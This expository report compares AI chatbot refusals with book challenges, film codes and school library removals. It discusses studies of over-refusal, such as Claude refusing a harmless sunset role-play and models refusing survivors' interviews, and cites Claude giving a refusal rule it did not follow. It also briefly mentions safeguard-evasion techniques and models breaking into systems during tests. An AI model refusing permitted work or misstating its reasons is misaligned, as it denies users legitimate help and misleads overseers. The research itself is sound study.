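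These counts can't rule out silent omissions by a model, which *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls "soft censorship". For example, a summary of *And Tango Makes Three* could leave out that both penguins are male without containing a refusal or a warning.

Violence came up less often for challenged books (76 percent) than for unchallenged ones (86 percent). Yu and colleagues think the models consider the purpose of violence and treat it as instructive in a classic, but a count of mentions can't show that. A simpler explanation is that the unchallenged books included *War and Peace* and *A Tale of Two Cities*, which contain a great deal of violence.

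The researchers acknowledge that their findings apply only to books that are controversial in the United States. Other countries have different borderline cases. *CSSBench* (2026), a safety test for Chinese-language models, includes a question about the literary value of the sex scenes in *Jin Ping Mei*, a classic Ming dynasty novel that Chinese censors have long treated as obscene.

Yu and colleagues also can't separate the effects of training text from those of preference training. They suggest that models learn which titles are controversial from news stories and the library association's press releases, and that later training determines how cautiously the models discuss those titles. If so, the models have learned why people object to the books, but that doesn't mean their responses reflect the same disapproval.

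### When the model has to handle the text itself

None of the 17 questions included a passage from a book or asked a model to write a similar one. Refusals can be much more common when the request itself contains the sensitive words. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44 percent of requests on average, although the researchers had explained that they needed the themes for their work.

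The models' most common stated reason for refusing was that the survivors' descriptions were too graphic. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, both central to the original interviews. They almost always refused passages containing a racial slur, even though the survivors used it without hostility in African American English. A model might therefore explain the themes of *The Hate U Give*, a frequently challenged novel about a police shooting, but decline to work on a chapter of it.

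Models refuse some of the same themes that book challenges target, but the refusals look more like responses to surface cues than an inherited tendency to hide the survivors' experiences. A model that avoided the subject of race would presumably have avoided *Beloved* too, but the models in the book experiment discussed the novel freely. The two studies used different requests and may have used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

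### Requests for romance and sex

Many people want chatbots to write sexual fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analysed about 573,000 English-language conversations from 2023 and 2024, in which people used ChatGPT's models for free and agreed to have their chats published. About a third of the conversations involved fiction, and 27 percent of those were sexually explicit. However, 2 percent of the fiction users produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. The service also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted material that ChatGPT was supposed to refuse.

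Gupta and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content in their recent reports on how people use their chatbots. The companies may have counted it in a broader category, but if they left it out because they didn't want to advertise the demand, that would fit the convergence explanation.

Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, compared how four models handled 20 role-play requests in the spring of 2025. Most asked the model to play the user's girlfriend, Amy. The requests ranged from watching a sunset together to graphic sex, with five at each of four levels. Lai scored each answer from 0 (complete refusal to play the role) to 4 (describing sexual activity).

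Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, including the one for a sunset scene. GPT-4o described a quiet hill at dusk but redirected the more explicit requests towards romance. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with the milder requests and refused the five most graphic. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, and sometimes said it would keep things respectful before describing kisses and undressing. Responses to one mildly suggestive request scored 0 for Claude, 1 for GPT-4o, and 4 for both Gemini and DeepSeek.

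As in Greene and Shapiro's test, such large differences probably reflect the companies' own decisions, and Claude's results fit Anthropic's ban on erotic chats. The ban doesn't explain why Claude refused to talk about a sunset, though. Perhaps Anthropic didn't want Claude to play a girlfriend at all, because it was worried about lonely users becoming attached to a chatbot rather than about indecency. Claude offered to help with other creative writing, and GPT-4o offered to write a romantic scene, so Lai's small study provides little evidence about whether either model would write a love scene for a novel.

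OpenAI has considered allowing erotica for adults if it can verify their ages. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reports that the company had postponed this "adult mode" several times and had set no launch date by September 2026. OpenAI's willingness to consider the feature suggests that its hesitation comes from concern about who might read erotica rather than a belief that it is indecent for everyone. The drafters of the film code also worried about who might see such material.

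Some refusals that look prudish may just be mistakes. *MMDT* (2025), a set of tests for models that handle images, prompted Meta's Llama 3.2 to write a five-sentence story about a doctor and a nurse, based on a photograph of two people. The model replied that it couldn't create sexually explicit content. When asked for a story about one person who was good at maths and another who wasn't, it responded with advice for people considering suicide. That reply had no apparent connection to the request, so the first refusal may not show that the model had absorbed the old jokes about doctors and nurses.

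### LGBTQ topics and identity terms

In the recent tests, models readily discussed LGBTQ people but didn't always treat them like everyone else. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), researchers sent a model mental health questions with and without a statement of the user's identity. Saying that the user was LGBTQ caused no refusals in 50 answers, but nine answers dwelt on the user's identity when the question didn't call for it. Saying that the user was straight never had this effect. *Unequal Voices* (2025) similarly found that texts models wrote about queer people focused on identity significantly more often than texts about others.

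A model can also leave gay characters out without refusing anything. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model continued a story about a nurse's wedding. The nurse was almost always a woman called Sarah, who married a man called Marcus. When the wording made the nurse a man, most versions gave him a female partner. The model probably learned this from its training text, in which most couples are a man and a woman, as they are in real life. A storyteller who follows the most common pattern isn't necessarily objecting to the others, whereas people who challenge *And Tango Makes Three* object to a story that someone has already chosen to tell.

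When a request is hostile, models tend to protect the groups that book challengers often object to. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested three models on 800 requests for offensive text, inserting each of 41 groups into every request. Across the three models, requests that attacked transgender people were refused more often than those that attacked men or women in general, though GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Among sexual orientations, all three models complied most often with requests that attacked heterosexual people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models had inherited the patterns of book challenges. However, a model trained to avoid insulting a group can also learn to avoid harmless questions about it, as the audit of Anthropic's data showed.

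Some refusals of requests for political persuasion look more like the challengers' objections. Li and colleagues quote Llama 2 (2023) declining to write a tweet in favour of legal abortion on the ground that it would not promote or glorify abortion. Claude 3 Haiku (2024) declined to write an email encouraging atheism. Its stated reason, that it doesn't try to persuade people to adopt particular beliefs, would apply equally to an email encouraging Christianity. Without a response to the opposite request, neither answer shows whether the model was taking a side or avoiding an argument.

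Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, compared the same model at different stages of training, which the book experiment couldn't do. They put 864 questions from opinion surveys conducted in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. Twenty-nine of the questions concerned subjects that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and acceptance of LGBTQ people. Models that had been through the later stages of training refused 23.9 percent of these sensitive questions, compared with 12.4 percent of harmless ones. Among the sensitive topics, questions about LGBTQ people had the highest refusal rate, at 42 percent.

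Intermediate versions of one of the models, OLMo-32B, are public. The model refused 9 percent of the sensitive questions after learning from example answers, 19 percent after preference training, and 36 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give were about as accurate after the final stage as after preference training.

Zahraei and colleagues also looked at the probabilities the models assigned to each possible survey answer when they refused. On the sensitive questions, these probabilities were slightly closer to the real survey results than the answers the models gave freely. The models had evidently learned from their training text what people in these countries thought, and later training stopped the models from reporting it.

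These refusals therefore came mainly from decisions made after the model was trained on its original text, which weakens the case that it inherited the challengers' norms from that text. Raters or the people who wrote the examples could still have passed on their own norms. Those norms need not resemble the challengers', since the accurate answer would often have been that most people in a country disapproved of homosexuality. GPT-5 refused the sensitive questions barely more often than the harmless ones, so a developer can avoid the problem.

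Some refusals come from separate filters rather than from training. For *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), Ostrow and Lopez asked models in 2024 how society views groups such as lesbians and nonbinary people. Gemini refused about a third of their requests under its usual safety settings, and they turned those settings off for the main experiment.

### Criticism of governments

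The clearest sign that outside restrictions can carry over into chatbots comes from politics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and it is funded through a trust Meta set up.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in each place. In other requests, it asked for an opinion, or for text that justified or joked about violence. The Board sent every request five times, in English and from Australia, with the separate content filters switched off, and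 collected 13,524 answers.

The models refused 34 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the others. The Board counted a flattering or neutral flyer as a refusal, so these figures include some requests that the models answered, but not in the way the user wanted. After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places as for the others. The estimate is very uncertain because it covers only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 27.

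The other requests showed no such gap. For both groups of places, the models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time and refused more than 90 percent of requests involving violence. The common-cause explanation would predict the near-uniform refusals on violence.

The models differed greatly on flyers and limericks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent of the requests about restrictive places and 16 percent of the others. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent and none, respectively. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of each group, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board also reports that Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent and 1 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. However, its separate table on Taiwan gives conflicting figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models, and some of the rows appear to have been swapped.

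Claude Sonnet sometimes explained its refusals by citing a rule it didn't follow. It declined all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and said it couldn't criticise any political leader in a protest. It then wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. As the Board points out, a model's explanation of its refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. The stated reasons in the gun violence study call for the same caution.

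One possible cause is real danger. Someone who hands out a flyer against the Thai king can go to prison, and the request mentioned an ongoing protest. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. The models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which makes sense if they were responding to the danger of a protest. But a user in Brisbane doesn't face that danger, and a warning would be more useful to them than a refusal.

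The laws don't explain the whole pattern. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent for the other permissive places. Turkey punishes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan that the Board requested. Both refused every flyer against Cambodia's king. Google and Meta have little to fear from Cambodia, so commercial pressure seems unlikely to be the reason. The models may have learned to associate certain monarchs with laws against insulting them, since Gemini's refusals often referred to such laws.

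That would mean the models inherited a state's rules, rather than a book challenger's, from their training text. The Board can't confirm this because it tested only the finished models. It thinks weak associations in the training text explain some of the differences, and later training explains the more consistent behaviour.

DeepSeek's models are a more obvious case of government influence. DeepSeek-V3 was favourable in all 60 answers where it offered an opinion on China's authorities. As in Greene and Shapiro's test, this could reflect state pressure or the company's own caution, but it could also come from the model's training text.

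A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 offers better evidence about training text. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reports that the study's researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers concluded that American models absorb government influence from text in languages where the state controls much of what people publish, though they found no evidence that any government had deliberately influenced the models this way. OpenAI faces much the same pressures whichever language a user types in, so convergence does not easily explain the difference.

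## Whether content restrictions tighten and fail to loosen

The Oversight Board tested the ten models in a single month, so its results can't show whether refusals to mock foreign leaders were becoming more or less common. Testing critics' claim that content rules tighten after each alarm and never loosen would require repeated measurements over years, and a definition of tightening precise enough that the claim could turn out false.

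### A testable definition

Suppose researchers send a chatbot the same borderline requests every month and measure its strictness as the percentage it declines. Let a be the average rise in strictness after a publicised harm, such as a crime that a chatbot helped to plan. Let b be the average fall after publicised over-restriction, such as a refusal that newspapers ridicule. After h harms and r cases of over-restriction,

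final strictness = starting strictness + (h × a) − (r × b).

The restrictions form a ratchet if a is well above zero and b is near zero.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot starts by declining 10 percent of requests. Over five years, six harms and three cases of over-restriction are publicised, and each harm raises the refusal rate by four percentage points.

| Fall after each case of over-restriction (b) | Strictness after five years |
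|---|---|
| 0 points | 34% |
| 1 point | 31% |
| 4 points | 22% |
| 8 points | 10% |

When b is four, the company reacts equally strongly to both kinds of complaint, but strictness still more than doubles because there were twice as many harms. A long rise in refusals therefore doesn't prove a ratchet. Researchers have to look separately at what happened after each complaint about over-restriction.

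They also have to wait long enough. The comics publishers adopted their code in 1954 and first relaxed it in 1971, so measured over the first 15 years, b would have been zero. It can also be negative for a while. When users complained in 2024 that Gemini was reluctant to draw white people, Google stopped it from drawing any people for six months.

Changes in danger also complicate the measurement. A novel's text stays the same, so new danger in the book can't explain a stricter rule about it. But a new chatbot may be able to help with a weapon when its predecessor couldn't, and a stricter rule would then be a response to that new ability, even if it arrived in the same month as a scandal.

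### Blame and copying

People usually blame whoever permitted something more readily than whoever withheld it, which helps explain why institutions are strict. They stay strict after the alarm has passed partly because an official who scraps an old rule will have to answer for the next incident, even if the rule would not have prevented it. Leaving the rule in place is safer for the official, who did not write it.

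Alarm may also reduce the amount of evidence people need. In the experiment in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, participants saw televisions and telephones and judged whether they were visiting a television factory or a telephone factory. When the television factory was the undesirable one, participants under threat needed to see a smaller proportion of televisions before deciding they were in it. Threat made no such difference when the television factory was desirable. A reviewer who has just read about a scandal might likewise need less evidence to call a borderline answer harmful. This would help explain why a might be large, but not why b might be small.

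AI companies also have a reason to loosen that school boards lack, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses customers to its competitors.

Another proposed mechanism is copying, in which one institution's restriction spreads to others. Utah's House Bill 29 of 2024 requires every public school in the state to remove a book once three school districts, or two districts and five charter schools, have removed it as sensitive material. The first statewide list, published that August, had 13 titles.

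A threshold of three sounds demanding, but Utah has 41 districts. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of removing a particular book, independently of the others. The chance that at least three do so is

1 − 0.95⁴¹ − 41 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁰ − 820 × 0.05² × 0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.34,

where 820 is the number of ways to choose two districts out of 41. A book that 95 percent of districts would keep therefore has about a one in three chance of disappearing from all of them. If the chance of removal in each district were 10 percent, the figure would be 79 percent. Districts that copy one another's removals would reach the threshold more easily still.

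Decisions to keep a book don't spread in the same way. If three districts reject a novel, the other thirty-eight have to remove it too, even if each of them has reviewed and approved it. The state board of education can vote to overturn a statewide removal, so b isn't zero by law, but b depends on the board choosing to defend a book that three districts have called indecent.

South Carolina reached a similar result through appeals. Under a regulation that took effect in 2024, a parent who disagrees with a district's decision can appeal to the state board of education, whose ruling binds every district. The board had barred 21 titles by May 2025.

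Before that, local removals were often reversible. Schools in Beaufort County, South Carolina, pulled 97 books in 2022 and returned all but a handful after committees read them. The American Enterprise Institute found that districts still listed most of the books on PEN America's 2021–22 list, which also suggests that many removals were brief or partial. Under the state regulation, a committee's decision to return a book is no longer final. Restrictions in these states fail to loosen mainly because of the law, and a legislature could make the law symmetrical by letting approvals from a few districts restore a book everywhere.

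AI companies have no such arrangement, so a refusal by three chatbots doesn't oblige a fourth to refuse.

### Judgements that drift

Restrictions could also tighten without any change in the rules if the people applying them gradually widen their idea of what is objectionable. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that this widening can happen within a single session.

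In the simplest experiments, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, the mixture stayed the same. For another, blue dots fell from half of the total to 6 percent. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning participants that blue dots would become rare didn't prevent this, and neither did instructing and paying them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called a narrower range of colors blue.

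The researchers then tested judgements more like a censor's. Participants looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided which were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the last experiment, participants acted as a research ethics committee and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. When unethical proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones.

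If raters of chatbot answers behave the same way, successful safety training would make their judgements stricter. As each new model gave fewer very bad answers, raters would begin to object to mildly bad ones. The effect reverses when very bad answers return, so it isn't a ratchet by itself, but a company that succeeded in removing them would only see raters' idea of a bad answer widen.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people miss more of what they are looking for. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer may find it in only 0.5 percent of images, and *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the classic result that observers miss more targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that low prevalence can reliably bias people in either direction, depending partly on whether they learn after each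 judgement if they were right. Levari's participants got no such feedback, and a rater judging whether a joke is offensive usually gets none either, because no test can settle the question. The greater risk for raters is therefore probably that their idea of what counts as offensive will widen.

The psychologist Nick Haslam has described a slower change over decades, which he calls "concept creep". He argues that terms such as bullying, trauma and prejudice have come to cover more. They can creep horizontally, to new kinds of conduct, as when bullying came to include online messages, or vertically, to milder cases of the same thing.

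Whether this is a problem depends on the case. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, which presents a measure of how broadly a person defines such terms, describes two common interpretations. One, often associated with the political left, is that people now recognise harms they used to tolerate. The other, often associated with the right, is that people have become oversensitive. A wider category could be moral progress, so a rule that covers more than it did in 1990 isn't necessarily too strict.

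Concept creep could affect refusal training through how raters interpret the word "harm". OpenAI's 2022 instructions told raters to look for physical, psychological and social harm, and a rater who interpreted the last two broadly would find many cases of them.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether safety raters drift as Levari's participants did. The closest test, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), concerned writing style. Four people looked for straw men (views that nobody holds) in 151 passages from research papers on language technology, and their counts ranged from 7 to 42. One coder felt increasingly annoyed, but that coder's labels showed no net shift. Another gave more "annoying" labels in a second batch on a later day, though the researchers' account of prevalence predicted fewer. That batch also contained more recent papers, so the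 difference may come from content, and two coders are too few to settle the question. The researchers suggest testing the effect directly by varying how many examples people see before the passages being measured. The same design would work for chatbot answers.

A company could also check for drift in its raters' judgments with little effort by slipping the same 100 answers into their work every few months. If the share they call harmful rises, their judgments have become stricter.

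A general drift toward strictness does less damage to preference data, because it doesn't change which of two replies a rater prefers. But each comparison marks one reply as worse, even when both are fine. As models improve, the rejected replies become milder, and a reward model trained only on recent comparisons might learn to penalise replies that earlier raters would have accepted.

AI judges avoid this kind of drift if they assess each answer with no memory of previous ones. However, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) describes how models acquire their own definitions of concepts such as toxicity during training, and these can conflict with the definition a user supplies. If a company loosens its written rule, its AI judge may therefore keep applying something closer to the old one.

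### Film ratings became more lenient

Hollywood's film ratings became more lenient even after studios had given up the Production Code, contrary to the idea that content restrictions only tighten. *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (Thompson and Yokota, 2004) compared films released between 1992 and 2003, using scores from websites that describe film content for parents. It found that films with the same rating tended to contain more violence, sex and profanity by the end of the period. If the websites' reviewers became stricter over those years, the scores would exaggerate the change.

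Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010) avoided that problem in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* by having trained coders analyse top-ranked films from 1950 to 2006. Violent films that would once have been rated R increasingly got the milder PG-13, but the researchers did not find the same pattern for sex. The evidence of loosening is therefore strong for violence and mixed for sex, which is the more common reason for challenging books.

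One reason for the leniency is that studios made more money from larger audiences, so they had a reason to argue for a milder rating every time. Parents who thought a rating too mild had no part in the negotiation. The studios were also organised, which is rarely true of a library's readers.

The ratings board may also have got used to what it saw. Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2014), in *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, showed 1,000 American parents a series of short film scenes. After the first scenes, parents thought the violent films suited viewers aged about 17 and over. By the last scenes, they had lowered the age to about 14, and the age they gave for films with sex fell by a similar amount. Levari's experiment with increasingly common blue dots would predict this result. A rater who spends weeks reading abusive chatbot answers could plausibly become more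 lenient too.

### Tracking refusals over time

The most useful repeated measurements of chatbots come from AI Watchman, a monitoring system that Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They matched 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects but including 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. About every two weeks in the summer of 2025, the system asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chatbot and, after its August release, GPT-5 to repeat each page. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

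Wikipedia pages are factual and fairly neutral in tone, so low refusal rates are unsurprising. GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, and the filter flagged 2.4 percent.

The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 comes almost entirely from refusals that cited the length of the text, which made up 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without those, the refusal rates are almost the same, at about 1.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 percent for GPT-5. The drop is therefore not a clear case of loosening, although Dai and colleagues note that it fits OpenAI's own description of GPT-5.

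GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs, giving its length as the reason, but it repeated more than 380 longer pages, so length was not always the real reason for a refusal. The true difference in strictness is probably between almost nothing and the threefold gap in the headline figures.

The count also leaves out answers that seem to comply but don't, such as a summary in place of the full text. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to favor partial answers over flat refusals, so a fall in refusals may partly reflect a change in how the model withholds content. Monitoring systems that only search for phrases such as "I can't repeat" will miss more of these partial answers as companies adopt this kind of training.

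Two subjects became more restricted while the system was running. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5 and the filter showed no such rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent soon afterwards. GPT-5's stated reason was that the pages contained "potentially dangerous procedural details" or medical doses.

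These percentages rest on very few pages. GPT-5's jump to 20 percent came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's refusals came from three. Each regular round tried a page only once, and models can respond differently to the same request, so Dai and colleagues repeated some of the requests to GPT-4.1 100 times:

| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
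| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 also did not comply with the "Abortion" page in the other 12 attempts, and these refusals were clearly not flukes. But there was no comparable set of 100 attempts from before the increase, so these attempts can't show how much had changed. GPT-4.1 had never refused the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular rounds, which shows the danger of relying on one attempt.

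Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, and note that Texas legislators were debating a bill to let people sue distributors of abortion medication. The bill passed on 3 September, after GPT-5 had begun refusing. The researchers say they can only speculate about a connection. A connection would support the convergence explanation, since fear of a lawsuit is a present-day pressure. A common cause is less likely, because an encyclopaedia's history of abortion did not become more dangerous between July and September.

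The monitoring covered about three months, so it provides some evidence about whether restrictions tighten but almost none about whether they later loosen. Such studies are rare partly because of their cost. The researchers estimated that running the system weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and that repeating every request to measure random variation could multiply that by 100.

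Tests of over-refusal cover a longer period. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused more than half of them, but the January 2024 version refused only about one in eight. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused nearly all of them, and its successor, Claude 3 Opus, still refused about nine in ten. The researchers had picked prompts that several leading models of the time tended to refuse, which makes those models look stricter than they were in ordinary use. But that selection can't easily explain why one company's model changed so much more than another's.

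The models that refused fewer harmless prompts also tended to refuse fewer harmful ones. OpenAI may have loosened GPT-3.5 Turbo's restrictions partly by accepting more risk, but even that would not have happened if restrictions could only tighten.

### OpenAI's rules on controversy and sex

In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to emphasise "intellectual freedom". The revision encouraged models to discuss politically and culturally sensitive questions, but still ruled out content such as detailed instructions for making a bomb. It loosened a written rule after years of complaints that chatbots were preachy and biased.

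The change also came shortly after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, as Dai and colleagues observe. That July, his administration announced that the federal government would contract only for models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". OpenAI may have both believed in the change and found it convenient. Whatever its motives, powerful people can push for looser rules as well as stricter ones, so b depends on who is complaining.

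OpenAI's plans for sexual content did not get as far. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution over users' mental health. He said it could now relax many of those limits and would allow erotica for verified adults. Altman replied to critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

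OpenAI delayed the launch twice. On 9 March 2026, it still planned to release the feature but wanted to work on more important things first, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it was concentrating on other products, according to TechSpot, and that it wanted research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). By September it still had not set a launch date.

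This is the strongest evidence that restrictions on expressive content tighten and fail to loosen. Customers wanted looser limits, and OpenAI's chief executive had said publicly that the existing ones were too strict, but the company still did not loosen them. The people who objected were inside the company or had influence over it, and they prevailed before the public had seen any erotic stories from the new mode.

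OpenAI's stated concern, unlike the film code's, is whether sexual chats harm the people who have them, especially those who grow attached to the chatbot. Wertham also claimed that comics caused psychological harm, but he campaigned first, and nobody checked his evidence for decades. If OpenAI does the research and publishes it, the results could justify either lifting the limit or keeping it. If the limit stayed in place to await research that never appeared, it would in effect be permanent.

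Someone who wants erotica from a chatbot can also go elsewhere. As TechSpot notes, Grok already had a "Spicy" mode and looser limits.

### Limits on hazards in 2026

For hazard content, 2026 was mostly a year of tightening, but Anthropic also made one large change in the other direction.

| Date in 2026 | Change at Anthropic | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 launches with some topics passed to a weaker model | Tighter | Greater ability to cause damage |
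| By 1 July | New filter against a technique for evading safeguards | Tighter | The technique had prompted US export controls |
| 7 August | About 85 percent fewer biology requests passed to a weaker model | Looser | Too many harmless requests caught |
| By 30 November | Pause in general release of new frontier models | Tighter | Misuse filters not good enough |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June safeguards as deliberately conservative. Filters called classifiers looked for risky requests and passed them to an older model. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and some of the redirected requests would be harmless.

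Biologists and curious users noticed the mistakes more than that figure suggests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic diverted almost all biology questions at launch. The blocking became a running joke, and some users lost access to the model partway through their work.

Anthropic had reason to be cautious because its tests showed that Fable 5 could beat experts on some biology tasks and give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift", meaning substantial help beyond what they could find elsewhere. But dangerous and useful biology overlap. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

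Over several weeks before the August change, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifiers used to separate permitted questions from dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users would get many more direct answers about lab results, symptoms and school biology, while the safeguards would still cover work such as virology and toxicology. The change did not follow from any finding that the model was less dangerous. The company had drawn the limit too widely because its filter was crude, then narrowed it two months later, after users complained, which is a positive b and a fairly quick response. In September, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again presented changes to safeguards as a response to customer feedback.

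Outside pressure played a larger part in the July tightening. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new classifier stopped the evasion technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The alarm had a real basis because the technique was a demonstrated weakness, but export controls would have made almost any company act quickly.

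The largest restriction came in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would hold back its most advanced models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused general releases until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause withholds a whole model, including its help with poetry and tax returns, because a few people might misuse a small part of what it can do.

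Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was not a response to a security incident or a credible fear of one. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

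The pause still came at a time of considerable alarm about AI. Models from several companies had broken into real systems during tests that summer, and Johnson describes a voter backlash against AI in the November elections. Amodei also hopes that competitors and legislators will follow Anthropic's example and adopt similar limits, which is a reason to publicize a pause widely whatever its cause.

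Measured capability still explains the pattern better than alarm does. Anthropic tightened its biology limits when it found a new danger in testing, and loosened them when it could tell dangerous questions from harmless ones more accurately. Alarm alone would not have produced the loosening in August, since public worry about AI was growing at the time. A company can measure whether its model helps someone grow a pathogen, but it has no agreed way to measure whether erotica or blasphemy does harm, so it has less evidence to cite when it wants to relax those rules.

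The release pause will be another test of whether restrictions fail to loosen. Amodei tied the pause to the quality of the classifiers, so if Anthropic still withholds its models after the classifiers reach the required standard, the restriction will have outlasted its stated reason.

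## School districts using AI to select books for removal

Some school districts were asking chatbots which library books to remove while AI companies were adjusting what those chatbots would discuss. The process usually begins when a state passes a law against some kind of content, often vaguely defined. School staff don't have time to read the thousands of titles they need to check, so someone asks a chatbot whether each book breaks the law, and staff use the answers to make a list of books to remove.

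### From Mason City to Texas

The first well-known case was in Mason City, Iowa, in August 2023, after a new state law banned library materials that depicted sex acts. Administrators compiled a list of commonly challenged books and crossed off those challenged for reasons other than sex. They then asked ChatGPT about the rest, using the law's wording (School Library Journal, *Iowa District Removes 19 Books*). *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reported that the assistant superintendent entered about 50 titles and the district removed 19.

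The district asked ChatGPT only about books that objectors elsewhere in the country had already challenged, and the chatbot shortened that list. The Brennan Center for Justice, which opposes using AI this way, says ChatGPT wrongly identified three books, according to K-12 Dive. Anyone could check the answers, though, because Iowa's question was whether a book describes a sex act.

Texas law is harder for a chatbot to apply. Senate Bill 13 bans "profane" and "indecent" material and refers to local community values, which a chatbot has little means of knowing. In Pearland, a Houston suburb, ChatGPT flagged 57 books, including a graphic adaptation of *Lord of the Flies*, according to an Austin American-Statesman story excerpted in beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*. The Katy, Leander and New Braunfels districts confirmed that they also used AI.

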